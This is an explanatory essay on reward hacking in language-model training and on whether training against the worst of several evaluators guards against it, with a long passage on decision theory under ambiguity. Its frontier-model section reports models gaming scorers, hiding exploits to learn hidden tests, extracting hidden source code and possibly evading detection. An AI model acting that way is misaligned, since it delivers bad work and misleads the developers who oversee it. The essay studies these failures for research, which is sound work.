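# Training a policy against the worst of several evaluators: what distributionally robust objectives guarantee against reward hacking

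## Gamed evaluators and the proposal to train on the worst score

Developers train large language models partly by having an evaluator score their responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores stand in for things developers want but cannot measure directly, such as working code or sound advice. Where the scores don't match what developers want, training can produce a model that earns high scores with bad responses. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, found no remedy that keeps working as models grow more capable.

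One proposed remedy uses several evaluators and trains the model on whichever one gives it the lowest average score. The rule comes from decision theory, where a *distributionally robust* decision maker judges an option by its worst expected result over a set of plausible probability models. The hope is that a response that exploits a flaw in one evaluator will gain little if another gives it a low score. How well this works depends on what errors the evaluators make and whether they make them on the same responses.

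### How a policy learns from scores

What training changes is the *policy*: a rule, here usually a language model, that gives a response to each prompt. It may be random, so that the same prompt draws different responses on different occasions. An *evaluator* is anything that scores a response during training. It can be a reward model (a second network fitted to human ratings), a language model acting as judge, a suite of software tests or a person. Write $R(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D$ for the distribution of prompts. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score,

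$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)].$$

One way to move towards that maximum is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes it in a simplified form. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the evaluator scores each. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, and the next round starts from the changed policy. No step uses *true quality*, meaning what the designers want from a response.

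Suppose a policy can answer a programming prompt in four ways. Evaluator 1 could be a test suite and evaluator 2 a language model that reads the code. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Trick A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trick B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Trick C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose developers train on evaluator 1 alone, and the first group contains one response of each kind. The mean score is 0.775. After GRPO's rescaling, trick A gets +1.17, trick C +0.65, the honest solution −0.39 and trick B −1.43. The first step therefore makes the honest solution, the best response in the table, less likely. As trick A spreads, the group mean climbs towards 1.0 and rises above trick C's score too. A policy's average score is the average of the four scores weighted by the responses' probabilities,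 so it is highest when the policy always gives the top-scoring response. Training on evaluator 1 alone therefore selects trick A, and training on evaluator 2 alone likewise selects trick B. In both cases true quality ends at 0.5, when 0.7 was available.

A policy can game an evaluator without being malicious, and the evaluator need not be especially bad. A score is true quality plus the evaluator's error, so a search for high scores favors positive errors as much as it favors quality. The harder the search, the more it turns up responses with large errors, often ones nobody had in mind when choosing the evaluator. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a clear example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward average speed, which is sensible because higher speeds go with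 shorter commutes in ordinary driving. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, so average speed rose as highway traffic moved freely, while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, which is more negative when the total commute is longer, fell from about −2,280 under the human-like driving policy to about −57,400.

The score alone gives no warning of this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the case of a verifier that only accepts or rejects, and assume that it accepts every correct response along with some wrong ones. The training objective is then the probability $p$ of acceptance. If a share $q$ of the accepted responses are wrong, the probability of a correct response is $p(1-q)$. Let $p$ rise from 0.6 to 0.8 while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4: reward has gone up by a third, and correctness has dropped from 0.54 to 0.48. In general correctness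 falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots mark rates of change during training. The left side is the loss from accepted responses turning into errors, the right side the gain from wider acceptance. There is also a feedback loop. Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a larger share adds to the pressure for more of them, though other forces in the same equations can outweigh it.

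### Two definitions of reward hacking

So far, "reward hacking" has meant high scores for bad work. A guarantee against it requires a more precise definition, and the literature offers two that differ in ways that matter here.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare orderings. Call the score that training maximises the *proxy reward*, with average $J(\pi)$, and write $J^*(\pi)$ for the policy's average true quality. The proxy is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

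$$J(\pi)<J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi)>J^*(\pi').$$

In the table, "always the honest solution" and "always trick A" are such a pair for evaluator 1, since 0.7 is less than 1.0 while 0.7 is more than 0.5.

Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, no fixed choice of rooms produces a reversal, but a randomised policy can. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on six days in ten, and nothing on the rest, averages 1.2 on both the proxy and the true scale. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true scale. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of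 all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders every pair of policies as true quality does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The result holds because average reward is linear in how often the policy does each thing, and two linear scales that differ in direction always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict. It counts a pair of policies as a reversal even if training would never find the one the proxy undervalues. In the paper's example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy may therefore do no harm in practice.

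Laidlaw and colleagues start from a complaint about what counts as a proxy. If someone trained on the true reward multiplied by −1, true reward would collapse, but nobody would call that hacking, because the inverted reward was never a reasonable stand-in. They also want a threshold, since mediocre results are not the same as a hacked objective. Both come from a *reference policy*, the policy before optimisation (they call it the base policy). A proxy must have a positive correlation with true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy does worse in truth than the reference policy did:

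$$J^*(\pi)<J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Whether training on evaluator 1 counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition depends on the reference policy. Suppose the table also includes a failed attempt that scores 0.2 with both evaluators and in true quality. If the reference policy gives 89% honest solutions, 10% failed attempts and 1% trick A, evaluator 1 correlates with true quality at about 0.95, and the policy's average true quality is 0.648. Training on evaluator 1 moves the policy to trick A, which has a true quality of 0.5, so this is reward hacking. If a weaker reference policy gives 49% honest solutions, 50% failed attempts and 1% trick A, the correlation is even higher, about 0.98, but the average true quality is 0.448. Training again ends at trick A, but this is not reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition because true quality has improved. By the ordering definition, evaluator 1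 is hackable in both cases.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accordingly describes Laidlaw's definition as the less strict of the two. The implication runs mostly in one direction. If optimising the proxy raises the proxy score but leaves the policy worse than the reference policy on the true reward, those two policies are a reversed pair. The weaker definition is the more useful target for a training method, because no realistic method could guarantee a proxy without reversed pairs, whereas a guarantee that the policy won't fall below its starting point is at least conceivable. That guarantee is modest, though, since a policy stuck on trick A can satisfy it.

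### Two cases from frontier models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the overrated feature was harmless. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. It compared responses to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the responses containing either word scored higher on that reward. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

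During training, creature words also increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, and OpenAI later found many of them in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. This is a simple example of optimisation amplifying a small evaluator error. It is weaker evidence of hacking in Laidlaw's sense, because OpenAI does not report that the models became worse overall than the ones they replaced.

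In the other case, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same test harness. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, if they were discarded. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement.

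Those scores came from a test and were not used for training. If the same behaviour earns the same scores during training, the training loop will reinforce it. Telling a model what its designers want does not help much. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models that exploited bugs in scoring code showed that they knew this went against users' intentions, and disavowed such strategies when asked. In one comparison from that work, which Rogero reprints, the hacking rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with the added line "Please do not cheat."

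Some newer models do much better on tests of this kind. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives December 2026 results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so high rates are not inevitable. However, a low rate of detected cheating is harder to interpret than a high one. METR warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour in later models could also mean that they had learned to evade detection.

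### Counting only the lowest average

Li and colleagues report that developers commonly use several rewards because no single one captures everything they want, and often add them up with weights. A high score on one reward can then offset a low score on another. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for short ones, its answer to a question about remainders shrank from a correct 205-token derivation to a wrong 8-token guess. The model gets the brevity reward every time it guesses, but gets the correctness reward only some of the time when it works the problem out.

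Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of training with one verifier, including every prompt, response and verdict, looks statistically the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. More data from that verifier therefore cannot show whether it accepted wrong responses, so a defence needs information from another source. Moya and colleagues use audits that reveal whether particular responses are correct, while the worst-score proposal uses further evaluators, which are themselves proxies.

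Take $k$ *evaluation distributions*, each consisting of a distribution of prompts $D_i$ and an evaluator $R_i$. Each gives the policy an average score $J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[R_i(x,y)]$. Training then seeks

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{i=1,\dots,k}\;J_i(\pi).$$

For each candidate policy, the inner step finds the evaluation distribution on which it scores worst, and the outer step looks for the policy whose worst score is highest. Only the lowest average counts, so raising the score from an evaluator that already rates the policy highly doesn't change the objective. If training raises the lowest average far enough, another becomes the lowest. In the programming example, the prompts are the same and only the evaluators differ, but the formula also covers one evaluator applied to several kinds of prompt.

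The minimum can be taken over more than a short list of evaluators. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes it over every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy, and describes the resulting max-min problem as standard in distributionally robust optimisation. The set over which the minimum is taken is called the *ambiguity set*, and the designers have to choose it without seeing true quality.

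## Ranking acts by the worst of a set of probability models

Decision theorists developed the max-min rule for choosing between options without knowing the relevant probabilities. They call each option an *act*, which yields a particular result in each state of the world. The person choosing doesn't know which state will occur. A *probability model* assigns each state a probability. The choice involves only *risk* if the person knows the right model, but also *ambiguity* if several models are plausible and nothing singles one out.

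### An urn with unknown proportions

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic illustration of the difference. *Aggregate then evaluate* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) adapts it to an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. If someone draws one ball at random, a bet on red wins with probability 1/3, which is pure risk. A bet on blue wins with an unknown probability anywhere between 0 and 2/3.

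Suppose every bet pays \$90 or nothing, and a person chooses first between red and blue, then between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow". Many people pick red and then "blue or yellow", the two bets with known odds. Let $p$ be the probability they give to blue. Preferring red to blue requires $p<1/3$. "Red or yellow" wins with probability $1-p$ and "blue or yellow" with probability 2/3, so preferring "blue or yellow" requires $p>1/3$. No single probability fits both choices. A different utility for money wouldn't reconcile them, because all four bets have the same two prizes.

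Ellsberg held that many reasonable people choose this way and do not want to choose differently. He wrote that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly, even though nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from their choices. One way to produce this behaviour is to keep several probability models and judge each bet by whichever model is least favourable to it.

Suppose the person thinks any number of blue balls from 20 to 40 is plausible and cares only about expected dollars. With a \$90 prize, each winning ball adds \$1 to a bet's expected value.

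| Bet | 20 blue balls | 30 blue balls | 40 blue balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Blue | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Yellow | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Red or yellow | 70 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The last column ranks red above blue and "blue or yellow" above "red or yellow", which matches both choices. If the range is the full 0 to 60, the bets on blue and on yellow are each worth nothing. The rule becomes ordinary expected value if the range shrinks to the single value 30.

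Under this rule, each act is evaluated by its own worst model, which is different from holding one pessimistic belief about the urn. A bet on blue does worst if the urn holds 20 blue balls, and a bet on yellow does worst if it holds 40 blue balls, but the same urn can't hold both 20 and 40. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, compare this to a game against a malignant Nature that moves after the decision maker has picked an act.

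### Axioms for the worst case

A formula that fits one pair of choices could still be arbitrary. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler asked which general principles of choice lead to it. In their setting every result is a lottery with known odds, so two acts can be mixed. In the half-and-half mixture of the bets on blue and yellow, for example, a fair coin determines whether the person receives what the blue bet or the yellow bet pays for the ball drawn. In general, $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)g$ gives the result of act $f$ with probability $\alpha$ and that of act $g$ otherwise, in every state.

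Two of their six axioms are substantive, and the other four are routine. The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive. Small enough changes in a mixture don't overturn a strict preference. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The person isn't indifferent among all acts.

*Certainty independence* concerns mixtures with a constant act, one that gives the same result in every state. If $h$ is constant and $0<\alpha<1$, then

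$$f\succ g\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha f+(1-\alpha)h\;\succ\;\alpha g+(1-\alpha)h.$$

The classical independence axiom, which leads to ordinary expected utility, requires this for every $h$, constant or not. The urn shows why someone who dislikes ambiguity might violate it. Red is worth 30 and blue 20, so red is preferred. Suppose each is mixed half and half with the bet on yellow. The red mixture is worth \$45 on average if the ball is red or yellow, which in the worst case covers 50 of the 90 balls, for a value of 25. The blue mixture is worth \$45 on average if the ball is blue or yellow, which always covers 60 balls, for a value of 30. The preference reverses because yellow does well exactly when blue does badly, so it hedges the bet on blue but not the bet on red. Mixing each bet half and half with a fixed payment of \$10 instead gives values of 20 and 15, which preserves the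 order. Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that the full axiom ignores hedging. They also think that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and are therefore less likely to reverse their preferences when the mixture is with a constant.

*Uncertainty aversion* states which way hedging may go. If the person is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, then any mixture of them is at least as good as either:

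$$f\sim g\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha f+(1-\alpha)g\;\succsim\; f.$$

The bets on blue and yellow are each worth 20. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so this mixture is worth 30. The coin replaces an unknown chance with a known one only because the urn's contents are already fixed when the coin lands.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms (leaving out the one that excludes universal indifference) exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a non-empty, closed and convex set $C$ of probability models such that

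$$f\succsim g\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP\;\geq\;\min_{P\in C}\int u(g)\,dP.$$

The utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit. Adding the remaining axiom makes the set $C$ unique as well.

It takes only a line or two to check that the formula obeys both of the substantive axioms. A constant act has the same expected utility under every model, so it passes straight through the minimum and shifts all values alike. For two acts $f$ and $g$,

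$$\min_{P}\bigl[\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P u(f)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_P u(g)\bigr]\;\geq\;\alpha\min_{P}\mathbb{E}_P u(f)+(1-\alpha)\min_{P}\mathbb{E}_P u(g),$$

since a single model has to serve for both terms on the left, while on the right each act can have its own. Equality holds if some model is worst for both acts at once. Mixing therefore helps only when the acts fail under different models. A later section takes up what this means for a trained policy that may itself randomise.

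Gilboa and Schmeidler prove the harder direction, from the axioms to the formula, by constructing the set $C$ of probability models. They replace each act by its list of utilities, one for each state, and use the preferences to give every list $a$ a value $I(a)$. Certainty independence implies that multiplying a list by a positive number multiplies its value by that number, and that adding a constant to every entry adds the same constant to the value. Uncertainty aversion implies that $I(a+b)$ is at least $I(a)+I(b)$. For each list $b$ with a positive value, they use a separating hyperplane to find a probability model $P_b$ under which $b$ has an expected value of exactly $I(b)$ and every other list $a$ has an expected value of at least $I(a)$. The set $C$ is the smallest closed convex set that contains all these models.

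The theorem therefore derives the set of models from a person's choices. Suppose someone betting on the urn cares about expected dollars, knows that 30 balls are red, and would swap either the bet on blue or the bet on yellow for \$20 in cash. This person acts as if the urn held between 20 and 40 blue balls, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

The choices also don't reveal why the range is what it is. Somebody may have counted 20 balls of each colour, or the person may know nothing about the proportions and be only moderately cautious. The ranking of acts is the same in both cases. Bariletto and colleagues point out that the size of the set reflects both how little the decision maker knows and how cautiously they treat what they don't know.

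Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a reading in which $C$ is given in advance, as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. This is closer to how an engineer uses the rule. Under this reading, their axioms support the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which minimises the largest expected loss rather than the largest regret. In 1950 Wald called the criterion reasonable, in general, when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter doesn't know it.

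### Two ways to separate risk from ambiguity

Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker maximises expected utility when the odds are known. Laeven and Stadje (2024), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, consider this a flaw in a description of real people, because experiments have long shown that people make choices between known lotteries that expected utility can't explain. Someone managing a system might also want a different criterion, such as one that gives extra weight to the lowest results, and Van Oosten and Wang's definition of a distributionally robust preference allows for this.

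The starting point is a *statistic* $\gamma$, which assigns a number to every probability distribution of payoffs. It must rise whenever the distribution improves in the sense of first-order dominance, meaning that the chance of getting more than $x$ is at least as high for every $x$ and higher for some. It must also satisfy a mild continuity condition. The mean qualifies, and so does the expected value of any continuous, strictly increasing utility function. The average of the lowest tenth of payoffs does not, because it ignores improvements in the other nine tenths, but it qualifies if even a small weight on the overall mean is added.

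A person facing ambiguity can use a statistic to evaluate an act in two ways. In what Van Oosten and Wang call *evaluate-then-aggregate*, the person computes the act's distribution under each probability model, applies the statistic to each distribution, and combines the resulting numbers, for example by taking their minimum or average. Most established theories of ambiguity have this form. In *aggregate-then-evaluate*, the person first chooses a single distribution that represents the act and already reflects any caution about ambiguity, and then applies the statistic once.

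They illustrate this with four acts on the 90-ball urn. $R$ pays \$4 on red, $B$ pays \$6 on blue, $Y$ pays \$5 on yellow, and $C$ pays \$1 whatever happens. Evaluating first requires 61 numbers for $B$, one for each possible count of blue balls, and another 61 for $Y$. Aggregating first requires one weight for blue and one for yellow, say 0.25 and 0.28. These add up to 0.53, less than the known probability of 2/3 that the ball is blue or yellow, and the shortfall expresses aversion to ambiguity. If the statistic is the mean, the values are 1.50 for $B$, 1.40 for $Y$, 1.33 for $R$ and 1.00 for $C$. If it is the expected square root of the payoff, a standard way to express dislike of risk, they are 0.61, 0.63, 0.67 and 1.00, which reverses the order. The weights haven't changed, so the whole reversal comes from the attitude to risk.

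A *distributionally robust* preference belongs to the evaluate-then-aggregate family. Write $X_{\#}\mu$ for the distribution of payoffs from act $X$ under the model $\mu$. A preference is distributionally robust if there are a statistic $\gamma$ and a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of models such that

$$X\succsim Y\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\gamma(X_{\#}\mu)\;\geq\;\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\gamma(Y_{\#}\mu).$$

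All the models in $\mathcal{Q}$ have to agree about events whose probabilities are known, such as drawing a red ball. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule that ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over $\mathcal{Q}$. Under this rule, a model is either in the set or out of it. *Variational* preferences, which include *multiplier* preferences as a special case, instead attach a penalty to each model, and a later section covers them.

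### Capacities and matching probabilities

The aggregate-then-evaluate family needs a way to arrive at the single distribution. Van Oosten and Wang use a *capacity* $\nu$, which gives each event a weight between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event gets at least as much weight as any event it contains. Unlike with probabilities, the weight of the union of two disjoint events need not equal the sum of their weights.

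The weights have a concrete meaning. A person could be offered a choice between two bets with the same prize. One wins if the ball is blue, and the other wins if a fair spinner, whose odds are known, stops in a marked sector. The experimenter adjusts the sector's size until the person doesn't mind which bet they get. The sector's probability at that point is the *matching probability* of blue. Because the prizes are the same, it depends only on the person's attitude to blue's unknown odds, and not on their attitudes to risk or money.

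For the person who considers 20 to 40 blue balls possible, the matching probabilities are 3/9 for red, 2/9 each for blue and yellow, 5/9 each for "red or blue" and "red or yellow", and 6/9 for "blue or yellow". The separate values for blue and yellow add up to 4/9, which is less than the 6/9 for "blue or yellow".

For an act with several possible payoffs, the capacity supplies the chance of getting more than each amount, and those chances define the representative distribution:

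$$\Pr(\text{payoff}>x)=\nu(X>x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Suppose an act pays \$2 on blue, \$1 on red and nothing on yellow. The chance of getting more than \$0 is the weight of "red or blue", 5/9, and the chance of getting more than \$1 is the weight of blue, 2/9. The act therefore counts as \$2 with probability 2/9, \$1 with probability 3/9 and nothing with probability 4/9, which gives a mean of 7/9 of a dollar. Preferences built this way are called Choquet preferences, after the mathematician whose integral they use.

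Van Oosten and Wang prove that five axioms characterise them. Four concern monotonicity, continuity and consistent treatment of known odds. The fifth and most important, *cumulative dominance*, requires a person to be indifferent between acts $X$ and $Y$ if, for every amount $x$, they are indifferent between betting that $X$ pays more than $x$ and betting that $Y$ does. The person's ranking of acts therefore depends only on how they would bet on each threshold separately. Under these axioms, the capacity in the formula is unique and equals the person's matching probability.

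### When the capacity amounts to a worst case

The *core* of a capacity is the set of probability models that give every event at least the weight the capacity gives it. For the urn, a model in the core must give red exactly 1/3 and blue and yellow at least 2/9 each. These are the models with between 20 and 40 blue balls (fractions included), which is the set we started from. The act that pays \$2 on blue and \$1 on red has its lowest mean in this set when there are 20 blue balls, and that mean is $(2\cdot 20+30)/90=7/9$. We got the same figure from the capacity, and the question is when the two methods agree in general.

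The answer depends on a property called *supermodularity*. A capacity is supermodular if, for all events $A$ and $B$,

$$\nu(A)+\nu(B)\;\leq\;\nu(A\cup B)+\nu(A\cap B).$$

A \$1 bet on $A$ and a \$1 bet on $B$ together pay the same in every state as \$1 bets on "$A$ or $B$" and "$A$ and $B$". If the statistic is the mean, the right-hand side is the value of holding both bets, and the left-hand side is the sum of their separate values. Supermodularity then means that combining bets never lowers their total value, which is close to the uncertainty aversion of Gilboa and Schmeidler. The urn's capacity satisfies this condition. The weights of "red or blue" and "blue or yellow" are 5/9 and 6/9, and those of the certain event and blue are 9/9 and 2/9, so both sides equal 11/9.

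Theorem 6 in Van Oosten and Wang states that a Choquet preference is distributionally robust if and only if its matching probability is supermodular.

Suppose the matching probability is supermodular, and fix an act $X$. The events "$X$ pays more than $x$" are nested, each one inside those for lower $x$. A known property of supermodular capacities is that, for any nested family of events, some model $\mu_0$ in the core gives all of them exactly their weights. Every other model $\mu$ in the core gives them at least as much, so

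$$\mu(X>x)\;\geq\;\nu(X>x)=\mu_0(X>x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Under $\mu_0$, then, the act is no more likely to exceed any given threshold than under any other model in the core. Every statistic respects this dominance, so $\mu_0$ gives the lowest number of any model in the core, whichever statistic the person uses. That number is also the Choquet value, because $\mu_0$ reproduces the representative distribution. Different acts may have different worst models, as blue and yellow do.

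For the converse, suppose a Choquet preference is also a minimum over some set $\mathcal{Q}$. Both formulas have to agree on acts with known odds, which forces them to use the same statistic (up to a change of scale). Applied to simple bets, they then give $\nu(A)=\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\mu(A)$, so every model in $\mathcal{Q}$ belongs to the core. For each act, moreover, some model in $\mathcal{Q}$ must match the representative distribution exactly. If they all did better, the strict monotonicity of the statistic would push the minimum above the Choquet value. Now take any two events $A$ and $B$ and consider the act that pays \$1 for each of them that occurs. Its thresholds are the events $A\cup B$ and $A\cap B$, so some model $\mu_0$ in $\mathcal{Q}$ gives both their exact weights, and

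$$\nu(A)+\nu(B)\leq\mu_0(A)+\mu_0(B)=\mu_0(A\cup B)+\mu_0(A\cap B)=\nu(A\cup B)+\nu(A\cap B).$$

The lowest probability over a set of models can fail to be supermodular, as an example with two coins shows. Each coin is known to be fair, but someone may have linked them so that they always match or always differ, and a cautious person considers both models. "First coin heads" and "second coin heads" each have probability 1/2 under both models. "At least one head" has probability 1/2 if the coins match and 1 if they differ, so its lowest probability is 1/2. "Two heads" has lowest probability 0, because it cannot happen if the coins differ. Supermodularity would require $1/2+1/2\leq 1/2+0$, which is false.

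An act that pays \$1 per head has a mean of exactly \$1 whether the coins match or differ, so its worst-case mean is \$1. The Choquet calculation gives a mean of only 50 cents, because the capacity assigns a 1/2 chance to a payoff above \$0 and no chance to a payoff above \$1. No single model has both of these worst-case probabilities, since the first comes from coins that match and the second from coins that differ.

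A Choquet decision maker with this capacity is averse to ambiguity under Van Oosten and Wang's definition, which only requires that the core isn't empty. But the decision maker doesn't rank acts by their worst case over any set of models. They also value a hedge less than either bet alone. A \$1 bet on either coin is worth 50 cents to them, while half of each bet together is worth 25 cents.

### What the theorem classifies

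Theorem 6 starts from Choquet preferences and identifies those that are also worst-case rules. Many worst-case rules are outside its scope, including that of the person who takes the minimum over the two coin models, which is distributionally robust by definition but has no Choquet representation. Cumulative dominance would make this person indifferent between \$1 per head and an ordinary 50% chance of \$1. The first averages \$1 under both models and the second averages 50 cents, so it's hard to fault the person for preferring the first.

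A minimum rule may not be a Choquet rule even when its matching probability is supermodular. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already noted that a set of models can be smaller than the core of the capacity it generates. Suppose there are three states and three models with probabilities, in sixths, of (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). The lowest probability is 1/6 for each single state and 1/2 for each pair, and these lowest probabilities are supermodular. An act that pays \$2, \$1 and \$0 in the three states has a worst mean of 5/6. Its Choquet value is 4/6, the mean under the model (1, 2, 3), which is in the core but isn't one of the three models the person considered.

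For the preferences the theorem covers, as in the urn, the same model is worst for an act whichever statistic is used to evaluate known odds. Outside the supermodular case, the worst model can change with the statistic, as it does with the two coins. For the act that pays $1 per head, the expected square root of the payoff is lower when the coins match (0.71 against 1), while the expected square is lower when they differ (1 against 2).

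Laeven and Stadje reach a related family of worst-case rules. Their statistic can reweight probabilities according to how the payoffs rank, and their axioms use a different kind of mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler hedge by tossing a coin to choose between bets, whereas Laeven and Stadje hedge by holding a share of each. A coin toss between the \$90 bets on blue and yellow gives \$90 with probability 1/3, while holding half of each gives \$45 with probability 2/3. Both average \$30, so the difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about expected dollars, but anyone who dislikes risk will prefer the shares.

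These results don't guarantee what a decision maker will actually get. The worst case is a lower bound only if the true model is in the set, and the axioms don't include that assumption. If the set allows 20 to 40 blue balls but the urn holds 10, the bet on blue averages \$10, which is below the supposed worst case of \$20. The axioms also don't specify how to construct the set from evidence. They rank acts that are already given, so the proofs don't cover what happens when a powerful search runs through a vast number of acts to find those with the highest worst case.

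### Is the rule too pessimistic?

The obvious objection to the rule is that it ignores every model except the one that makes an act look worst. *Knightian uncertainty* (another name for ambiguity), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection with examples such as a lopsided tennis match that has already finished. You know that one player was much stronger but not which, so you admit two models, one in which Anabel certainly won and one in which she certainly lost. Someone offers you a bet on the player of your choice at a billion to one. Whichever player you pick, you are certain to lose your stake under one of the models, so following the rule means refusing the bet.

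This is a fair objection to a set that contains both certainties, but with a narrower set the rule rejects far fewer bets. The person who considers 20 to 40 blue balls will stake \$1 on blue if a win returns at least \$4.50, while someone who assumed 30 blue balls would accept \$3. Caution therefore makes the first person turn down bets that return between \$3 and \$4.50. But the rule provides no basis for choosing 20 to 40 as the range, and a defender who narrows the set whenever the answers look silly is using some other standard to choose it.

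The essay's next objection is that someone who follows the rule must guard against the worst case forever, however favorable conditions turn out to be. This is true if the set of models never changes. The axioms allow a person to draw a few hundred balls, replacing each one, and then narrow the range, but they don't require it because they only describe preferences at a single moment.

A subtler objection is that the rule guards against unknown odds but not against risky gambles with known odds, which isn't the kind of caution people expect. In the essay's game, you face one of two boxes without knowing which. Drawer B pays a small sum in either box. In the worse box, drawer A loses \$1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred but has a higher expected value than drawer B. (With an invented prize of \$99,500 the other time, its expected value would be \$5.) The rule assumes the worse box, so it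 chooses drawer A. The essay's conclusion is that caution belongs in the utility function. If losing \$1,000 hurts more than the rare prize would please, the utilities should reflect that, and ordinary expected utility will avoid the gamble.

That advice works for drawer A, where in Van Oosten and Wang's framework it means choosing a more cautious statistic, without using the set of models. It doesn't work for the 90-ball urn, where every bet has the same two prizes and no utility function with a single probability for blue produces both common choices. The essay grants that an expected-utility maximiser can imitate such behaviour, but only with strange assumptions, such as that the ambiguous part always resolves against them. It treats the need for these assumptions as evidence against the behaviour, whereas Ellsberg thought the behaviour was evidence against expected-utility theory. The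 disagreement is about whether a reasonable person may treat known and unknown odds differently, which a representation theorem can't settle.

A more modest defense of the rule uses the worst case to settle comparisons that depend on which model is right. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes two standards that share one set of models and one utility function. It is "objectively rational" to choose $f$ over $g$ if $f$ has at least as high an expected utility under every model in the set. It is "subjectively rational" if $f$'s minimum expected utility over the set is at least as high as $g$'s. Any choice that meets the first standard also meets the second. But the first standard often doesn't settle the choice. Betting on red is better than betting on blue if the urn holds 20 blue balls and worse if it holds 40, and the person still has to choose. Using the minimum is defensible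 in such cases, but averaging over the models would also preserve every ranking that holds under all of them, so the argument doesn't single out the minimum.

The case for ranking acts by the minimum is stronger when something really is working against the decision maker. *Knightian uncertainty* accepts playing defensively against an adversary, but objects to a rule that assumes one in every situation.

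## From acts to trained policies: when the worst case bounds true quality

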